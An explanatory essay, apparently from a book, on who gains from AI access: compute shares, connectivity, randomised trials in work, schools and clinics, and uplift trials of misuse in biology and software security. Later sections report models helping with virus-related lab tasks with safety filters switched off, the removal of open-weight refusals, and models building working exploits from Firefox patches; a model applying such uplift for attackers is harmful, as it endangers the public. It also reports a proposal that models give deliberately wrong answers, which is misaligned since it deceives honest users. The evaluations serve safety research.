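Through the IndiaAI Mission, India's government aims to buy chips and share them among people who couldn't afford their own. In a book for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Chandola and Sarma (2026) describe this as part of a wider plan to offer computing power, data and common technical standards to everyone. The government reported that the programme had gathered about 38,000 chips by the end of 2025. Even if every chip were as fast as an H100, together they would provide about 2% of the computing power OpenAI was using and 0.2% of the world total.

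India's programme can give many researchers a useful amount of computing power or help one developer build a large national model, but it can't do both at the same time. Epoch estimates that a million H100s could handle dozens of training runs as large as GPT-4's at once, so India's whole pool could perhaps manage one or two. If the government instead divided the chips among 1,000 research groups, each would get 38, about as many as the university department with $1 million could buy.

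Many countries have little computing power. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, and only 5% of the region's data centres are ready for AI, according to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*. Capacity per person is about a thirtieth of the world average. Few rich countries have much training hardware either. An OECD pilot study of nine cloud providers found that only 13 OECD members hosted computing power suited to training, as OODA Loop reports.

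The World Bank expects poorer countries to gain more from "small AI" than from trying to build leading models. By small AI it means cheap tools for particular tasks that farmers, teachers and health workers can use even with little bandwidth or computing power. This focus is sensible given the cost of training, and open weights make it more practical because local developers can adapt an existing model. Relying on existing models also leaves these countries dependent on foreign companies that may stop publishing them.

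### Electricity, internet, skills and language

People can use a hosted model on a cheap phone because the computation happens in a data centre. They still need electricity, an internet connection and some basic skills. Microsoft compares how many people have each.

| Share of people who have or use it | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
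| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Generative AI, early 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

In the South, 11% of people have no electricity, another 23% have electricity but aren't online, and about 18% are online but lack basic digital skills. Connecting people who already have electricity could therefore reach about twice as many people as extending the electricity supply.

These barriers explain most of the gap in AI use, but not all of it. Adjusting for internet access alone reduces the ratio between North and South from 1.8 to 1.3. Dividing AI use instead by the share of people with digital skills gives 39% in the North and 32% in the South, a ratio of 1.2. This calculation is rough, because some people use chatbots without the skills that official surveys ask about.

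Counts of internet connections also don't measure their quality. According to a chapter in Chandola and Sarma's book, farmers in India, where 52% of people are online, need a fast connection in their fields at any hour because they can lose a crop if advice arrives late. The World Bank says unreliable electricity, slow broadband and low adult literacy hold back businesses in South Asia. About 23% of formal firms in India report using AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and the gap is wider for advanced uses.

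Language is a separate barrier. Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little written material for models to learn from, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. Using AI can also cost more in some languages than in others. Developers charge by the token, so the same conversation costs about twice as much in a language that the model splits into twice as many tokens.

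The language barrier can shrink quickly for languages with plenty of written material. On a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. GPT-4o narrowed the gap to 9 points in 2024, and on a harder version of the test in 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Japan is rich and has a vast amount of text online, so this is weak evidence about Malawi. The evidence from Laos is more encouraging, as the share of its people using AI rose by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. That was one of the fastest increases in the world, though from a low level.

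### Can money buy a better model?

Karpathy's claim that AI favoured individuals depended on rich and poor people using the same model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given result is falling 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best models is rising 3- to 18-fold. If the best answer AI can give to a hard problem costs $1 today, an equally good answer would cost 10 to 20 cents in a year, but the best answer then available would cost $3 to $18. Someone with a dollar to spend would get a better answer than before but could no longer afford the best one.

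This makes it hard to offer the best model for free. Giving a billion people one 4.8-cent answer a day would come to $17.5 billion a year at Anthropic's prices, about a third of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. Ten answers a day would come to $175 billion. A company's own costs are lower than its prices, but a free service on this scale still has to limit use of the best model or offer a cheaper one. Anthropic's plan to charge for Fable 5 by use shows that even paying subscribers can face such limits.

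The difference is greatest for agents, which can use millions of tokens on one task. In the UK's hacking tests, a single long run of a leading closed model cost about $85. Someone who can afford many runs gets better results from the same model. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 20, a company that can pay for 100 attempts has over a 99% chance of success, compared with 5% for a person who can pay for only one. This works only if the attempts are independent and the company can recognise a correct answer, as it often can with software or a mathematical proof.

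People inside AI companies already use agents on a scale that few outsiders could afford. Valued at customer prices, coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That pace can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but it suggests that people who don't pay for their own use find much more to do with agents. Employees of some developers, and approved organisations, can also use models that the public can't buy.

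Revolut's and SAP's decisions are evidence on the other side, because both companies could have paid for the best models but chose cheaper ones for some of their work. More efficient chips may also lower the price of agents. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power in general.

Karpathy's condition therefore still roughly holds for everyday questions, where a cheap model is often good enough and a richer user gains little by paying more. It no longer holds for long, difficult tasks whose results are easy to check, because users who can pay for more attempts have a better chance of success.

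## Trials of what people gain from access

Low prices let more people use a model, but using one doesn't always help. Researchers measure the benefit with randomised trials, in which people are randomly assigned to work with or without the model. Most of these trials show a gain, but some show none, and a few groups have done worse with AI than without it.

Many trials give results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's scores are. A gain of 0.3 SD would move a student from 50th place to about 38th in a group of 100. Gains on different tests are only roughly comparable, because scores are easier to raise on a narrow test than on a broad one.

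### Customer service and office work

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30 to 34%, while the most experienced improved little. The assistant seems to have passed on the methods of the best agents, who had the least to learn from it. The company introduced it before ChatGPT existed, so these figures come from an older generation of AI.

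*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a newer field experiment at Alibaba that had less impressive results. AI shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings, but it didn't reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, so agents were faster but no better at solving problems. The tool also disrupted the work of the top performers.

The table gives three other early results, which Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* Each study compared work done with and without an AI tool.

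| Who took part | Average gain with AI | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| 444 professionals with degrees, doing writing tasks | Quality rose by 0.45 SD and time fell by 0.83 SD | Those who did worse without AI |
| 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, doing tasks that suited AI | 12.2% more tasks, 25.1% faster, with quality more than 40% higher | The weaker consultants, who improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the stronger half |
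| 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks | The less experienced |

Employers had already selected all these people for similar jobs, so the studies provide little evidence about people with very different levels of education. Cruces and colleagues addressed this gap with a trial of 1,174 Argentine adults in late 2025. Participants had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the others had no AI.

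Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations (SD) higher than the less educated group. AI raised the better-educated group's score by 0.834 SD and the less educated group's by 1.242 SD, which reduced the gap by three-quarters, to about 0.14 SD.

Participants then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher than those who hadn't, so they had learned something. But they scored 0.2 SD lower than better-educated people who had also used it. The experiment took about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether AI would narrow the gap in a real job.

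### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half of them could consult a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp, the country's main messaging service. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

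The final version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear average effect of an AI adviser on business owners' revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence that the two groups differed is stronger than the evidence for the size of either effect.

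Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. A model can suggest cutting prices or advertising more, but the owner has to know whether that makes sense for a particular car wash. Weaker owners seem to have chosen less well. GPT-4 is now an old model, and better advice might reduce the harm, but owners would still have to choose among several reasonable suggestions.

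### Experienced programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

A follow-up began that August with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for ten people from the original trial and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals ran from a substantial saving to a 9% slowdown, so the true effect could be zero for either group.

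METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for three of a programmer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 15%. But if the programmer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

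METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR believes the true gain was probably larger than its estimate. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This supports METR's explanation, since the tasks people withheld were probably ones where they expected large time savings.

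The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to programming in late 2026. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge whether a tool helps them, which makes surveys of satisfied users hard to interpret.

### When AI narrows or widens gaps in skill

Studies of programmers conflict on whether AI narrows or widens inequality between workers. In the early trials, less experienced developers gained most, but a study of more than 160,000 developers, which Cruces and colleagues also cite, found the gains concentrated among experienced ones. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* offers a theory that can explain such conflicts. In its model, a job consists of several tasks, and workers can do each task themselves or hand it to AI. The effect on inequality depends partly on whether people who are weak at the task AI takes over are also weak at the rest of the job.

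Suppose a job consists of drafting and judging, each scored out of 10, and AI can do only the drafting. The scores are invented.

| | Ana's total | Ben's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana is better at both: 8 and 8, against Ben's 3 and 3** | | | |
| No AI | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| AI drafts at level 6 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| AI drafts at level 10 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| **Ana drafts at 3 and judges at 8; Ben drafts at 6 and judges at 3** | | | |
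| No AI | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| AI drafts at level 6 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| AI drafts at level 10 | 18 | 13 | 5 |

If Ana is better than Ben at everything, AI narrows the gap between them by making up for his poor drafting. If drafting is her only weakness, AI removes that weakness and widens the gap. Once AI drafts better than either of them, only their judgement separates them. A trial that finds a narrower gap with one model therefore can't show how a stronger model would affect the gap.

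The example assumes that people know when AI does a task better than they do. The weaker business owners in Kenya apparently didn't, which is how access could leave them worse off than having no adviser.

### Schools and universities

A student can finish an exercise with AI and learn nothing from it, so trials in education need to test students without AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey one of two versions of GPT-4, or no AI, while they practised mathematics. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other was instructed to give teacher-written hints instead of full solutions.

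During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutoring version than without AI. When the students later worked alone, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who never had AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, students had relied too heavily on the ordinary version, and those with AI overestimated how much they had learned.

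A trial of a free chatbot in Nigeria had a better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on an after-school English programme at nine public schools in Benin City in the summer of 2024. Students aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied the opening prompts, walked round the room and kept students on task. Places were allocated at random among students who had volunteered.

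Students with a place in the programme scored 0.31 SD higher on a final test of English, computer skills and knowledge of AI. Their gain in English alone was 0.23 SD. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on the school's regular English exam, which covered the whole year's material, so the programme did more than prepare them for the researchers' own test. Students at every level benefited, but those with higher marks and richer families gained more. Girls also gained more than boys, which made up for their lower starting scores.

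De Simone and colleagues equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That figure depends as much on how little students normally learn in a year as on the chatbot. The programme also gave students up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, while the comparison group got none. The trial shows that the whole package worked, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of extra study time.

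Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same amount of time. They asked 211 American undergraduates to spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Students in half the rooms were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did, nearly always ChatGPT with GPT-4o.

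On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students in those rooms scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others. A week later they were 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead, though this result is less certain. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the first gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

The benefit seems to depend on what students ask AI to do. Those who used it to explain ideas kept most of their advantage on the test. Those who had it write for them handed in much better essays on the first day, but a week later, writing without it, they did no better than students who had never had AI. This comparison is weaker than the main result because students chose how to use AI, and because only 9% of the users, probably fewer than ten people, left the work entirely to it.

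Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. The Turkish result therefore shows a risk of one way of using AI, but it isn't typical. Many of the tools in the 14 experiments had special instructions or restrictions, however, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent trials, which studied 7,200 students over three terms, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses, including practice questions, coaches that answered with further questions, and characters for role-play. Randomly chosen classes got the tools immediately, and the rest waited a term.

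The instructors' tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 SD. The confidence interval is wide (0.06 to 0.59 SD) because the trial randomized whole classes rather than individual students, and the analysis covered only 44 classes. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because it didn't compare the instructors' tools with a standard chatbot. Students' engagement and satisfaction didn't measurably change, so an ordinary course evaluation would have missed the benefit.

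*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the exercises with little guidance. Students learned equally well from AI and human tutors, to within 0.25 SD. That margin is larger than the average gain in the 14 experiments, so one kind of tutor could still be noticeably better. Even so, most families can't afford a private tutor, and many of them could afford a chatbot.

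### Clinics and patients

In Nairobi, a chain of clinics called Penda Health developed AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Doctors who later read the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Penda and OpenAI employees wrote most of the study.

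The effect on patients was much less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more rigorous trial at the same chain, which randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. Once adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, though a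 small one is possible.

The model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so even a small benefit might be worth the price. The trial was too small to measure rare harms or benefits. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Better notes don't always mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, to write a care plan for each of 660 patients and then revise it after reading a model's advice. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University doctors who saw only the paperwork preferred the revised plans. Doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the illnesses detected.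 The error reductions in Nairobi may therefore also overstate how much patients benefited.

Members of the public did even less well with AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical cases and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

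| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People without a model, compared with those using one | Better | About the same |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one. Users of Llama 3, an open-weight model, had much the same difficulty as users of the closed GPT-4o. The trial took place in autumn 2024, so people might do better with current models, especially ones that ask more questions. The written cases also left out the fear and urgency of a real illness.

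### Why access alone may not help

Some people fail because they don't know what to tell the model. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message in 16 of them left out necessary information. A doctor would have asked for it. In Argentina, better-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant better, which helps explain why they stayed slightly ahead.

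More of the medical failures happened after the model had given a useful answer than before. The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full description and in about 69% when they talked to a person, but fewer than 35% of users' final answers included one. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users listed, 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

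Trained staff had similar trouble. The health workers in Kano followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20% and partly followed another 57%, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. A person in charge therefore won't necessarily catch the model's mistakes or use its good advice.

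The task also has to suit the model. A support agent's assistant receives the customer's question, and similar questions come up every day. The model in Kano received only a health worker's notes. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms a doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but it closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'.

Good design and supervision can make up for some of these weaknesses. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the tool run automatically. It showed a green mark when it found no problem, a yellow one for optional advice and a red warning that clinicians had to read. The benefits grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The share of visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% during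 the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged.

This support takes staff, time and money, and most people who open a free chatbot have none of it. Results from a supervised classroom or a carefully designed clinic tool are therefore likely to overstate how much the same model helps people who use it on their own. The trials by Bean and colleagues and by Contractor and Reyes are closer to ordinary use, but their results differ. Undergraduates could learn from a chatbot at their own pace and check it against a text, while people with a medical case had to give the right facts and recognise the right answer at once.

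### From single tasks to whole economies

A large gain on one task can save little time across a whole job. If AI lets someone do 15% more per hour on tasks that fill a fifth of the working day, it frees only about 2.6% of their time. Chatbot users in a 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark estimated a similar saving of about 2.8% of their working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). These estimates predate today's AI agents.

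Adding up individual gains can also overstate the total. If a car wash in Nairobi earns more because its AI adviser helped it win customers from the car wash next door, the owner is better off but the city's economy may not be. On the other hand, comparing users with non-users misses benefits that reach both, such as new drugs. Short trials also end before companies have reorganised their work around AI, and the larger gains may come from that reorganisation. None of these trials compares individuals with organisations, so they can't settle Karpathy's claim that individuals benefit more.

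Trials of a fixed task also don't measure effects on hiring. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, reports that after companies adopted generative AI, they employed far fewer junior staff than companies that hadn't, while the number of senior staff hardly changed. This evidence is observational, and companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. But a tool that makes call-centre novices a third more productive can reduce the number of novices employed there even as it narrows the performance gap between workers.

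## Controlled tests of misuse in biology and software security

Trials can measure how much AI would help people do harm, as well as how much it helps them do their jobs. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with a language model and the internet, and a similar group attempts it with only the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift. Because both groups can search the internet, this is a fairly direct test of marginal risk.

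Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use a harmless substitute, such as a written plan, an exam question or a safe virus. Every substitute leaves out part of what a real attacker would have to do. Hacking tests can be more realistic, because researchers can build a real attack and try it on their own computers. But most hacking tests compare one model with another and include no comparison group of people working without AI.

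### The first trials in biology

In January 2024 the American research organisation RAND published one of the earliest uplift trials, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. About a dozen small teams had up to seven weeks to plan a large biological attack on paper. Some used only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

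OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

In trials this small, a result that isn't statistically significant may mean that the model doesn't help, or that it helps a little but the trial had too few people to detect the effect. Both trials also graded written answers, so they couldn't show whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory.

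### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people from the Boston area worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant experience.

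Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but the network blocked AI tools. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

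The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

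So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes the main result hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the three tasks. Because fewer did, they combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, to 2.62. A modest benefit fits the evidence best, but the trial can't rule out no benefit.

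The participants' records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner, but their orders were no more likely to be correct. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show what healthy cells and careful handling look like. Over the weeks, AI users came to find the models less helpful, while people without AI grew more confident that a model would have helped.

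The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, which would have made it hard to switch to a more convenient one afterwards.

### Novices at a computer

A trial of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific training and could program. Most did one longer task, either with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

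Novices with AI answered about 17% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The AI group's share of correct answers was about three and a half times the other group's.

On a virology problem-solving test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and expert virologists without AI 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31%. In molecular biology, experts scored higher than novices with AI, at 32.5% compared with 25.3%. These comparisons may favor the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

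AI provided no benefit on one task, which involved designing a virus. Everyone received the scientific paper describing the underlying method, and people without AI scored slightly higher (58.2%) than people with it (53.4%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI mainly helps with such a task by finding the right source, which participants already had. That explanation is plausible, but this is their least reliable result because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and models sometimes refused to help.

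Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure comes from what participants happened to write in their answers and notes, and a model is less likely to refuse an exam question than an openly malicious request. Still, it suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely hindered people asking for technical help with risky biology.

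Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might stop an attacker more effectively than refusals, because an attacker who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But wrong answers would also mislead students and vaccine researchers who asked the same question, and they would have no way of knowing.

### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials took place around the middle of 2025 and used many of the same models, so differences between models explain little of the gap, and differences between the tasks explain much more. When the task is to answer a question, a model can supply the whole answer for the person to copy. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. In molecular biology, they scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of people with AI.

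In a laboratory, someone also has to notice that a culture looks unhealthy, keep it free of germs and work out which step went wrong. A model can describe these tasks, but it can't do them for the user. A beginner may not know what to tell the model or when its answer is wrong, much like the members of the public who used chatbots to assess medical cases. Good scores on biology questions are therefore poor evidence that a model would help a beginner do the work.

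A small gain on each task can still produce a larger gain over a long project. Suppose a beginner has a 30% chance of completing each of three independent stages, and so a 2.7% chance of completing all three. If AI raised the chance for each stage by a factor of 1.4, to 42%, the chance of completing all three would be 7.4%, or 2.7 times as high. The laboratory trial found no sign of this effect, since slightly fewer people completed the central tasks with AI than without it, but far too few people succeeded to rule it out. One stage that AI doesn't help with can also hold up the whole project, as assembling DNA did for many participants.

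By the end of 2026 the models in both trials were more than a year old. Newer ones probably make fewer of the mistakes that caused trouble with the DNA assembly, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that already make fewer errors in analysing sequences. People have also had more practice at using AI, so the uplift is likely to be higher now, at least for planning and design. Better answers would help less with a beginner's manual and observational skills, although software that controls laboratory machines could eventually replace some of those skills. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Only another laboratory trial with current models could show how much has changed.

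The trials also provide little evidence about people who already have training. A graduate student in biology could recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question, so AI might help them more than it helps a beginner. Far fewer people have this training, but they start much closer to being able to cause harm.

### Worst-case tests of downloadable models

Hong and colleagues needed the companies' cooperation to switch off the safety filters, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its trained refusals. A useful safety test of an open-weight model therefore has to estimate what the model could do after a skilled attacker modifies it, as well as how it behaves at release.

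Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats. For the biology tasks, they also let it browse the web. Even after this training, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it wasn't a large advance.

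This is a much stricter test than asking an unaltered model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. Its conclusion still depends on OpenAI's own threshold and on the training methods its staff knew about in 2025, and people can keep improving downloaded copies with newer methods. The comparison with existing open-weight models also doesn't account for how small increases add up from one release to the next.

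Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology than unfiltered models and did about as well on unrelated subjects.

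O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which was more than ten times better than earlier safeguards that developers add after training. An attacker might still be able to alter the models, but would have to find the right material and pay for a substantial amount of training.

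The main limitation is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in a question or connects the model to a search engine, because filtering doesn't remove the model's ability to understand a document. The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and a more capable model may be able to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking, because finding and fixing software flaws takes much the same knowledge as exploiting them. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that a recent preprint found no current method of protecting an open model that withstands every kind of tampering.

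Not all developers publish tests like OpenAI's. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, and independent researchers later evaluated it themselves. They found that it knew about as much as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 about subjects with both peaceful and dangerous uses, but refused far fewer requests related to weapons. It was competent at hacking but worse than the best closed models at finding and exploiting flaws without help. The researchers tested only the model, so their results don't show how much better a person would do with Kimi K2.5 than with a search engine. The lab trial is a reason not to assume that strong answers would lead to equally strong practical results.

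### From a published fix to a working attack

In software security, AI can help attackers use the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix (a patch) and its arrival on people's computers. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the changed lines often reveal the flaw. Attackers can then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to break into computers that don't have the patch yet.

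Mozilla adds many fixes to Firefox's public code before releasing them in a new version of the browser, so even people who install updates immediately get those fixes after they become public. Companies often add a further delay. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that they may need to test a patch in case it crashes their systems, and that installing one can mean taking a system out of service. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched.

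Defenders used to have some time to install a patch because working out an exploit from it was slow and took specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. The security company Mandiant analyzed 25 flaws in 2020 and found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster Anthropic's models could do this work. They gave six models 18 recent patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The models had no internet access and had to work from the code changes. Each model first had to crash the unpatched program, to prove it had found the flaw, and then use the crash to run its own code.

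Mythos Preview crashed the program using 14 of the 18 flaws and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which was on sale to the public, built two when Xiao and colleagues switched off its safeguards. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The typical patch in this group had been public for 19 days before it reached users, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had more than two weeks to use an exploit.

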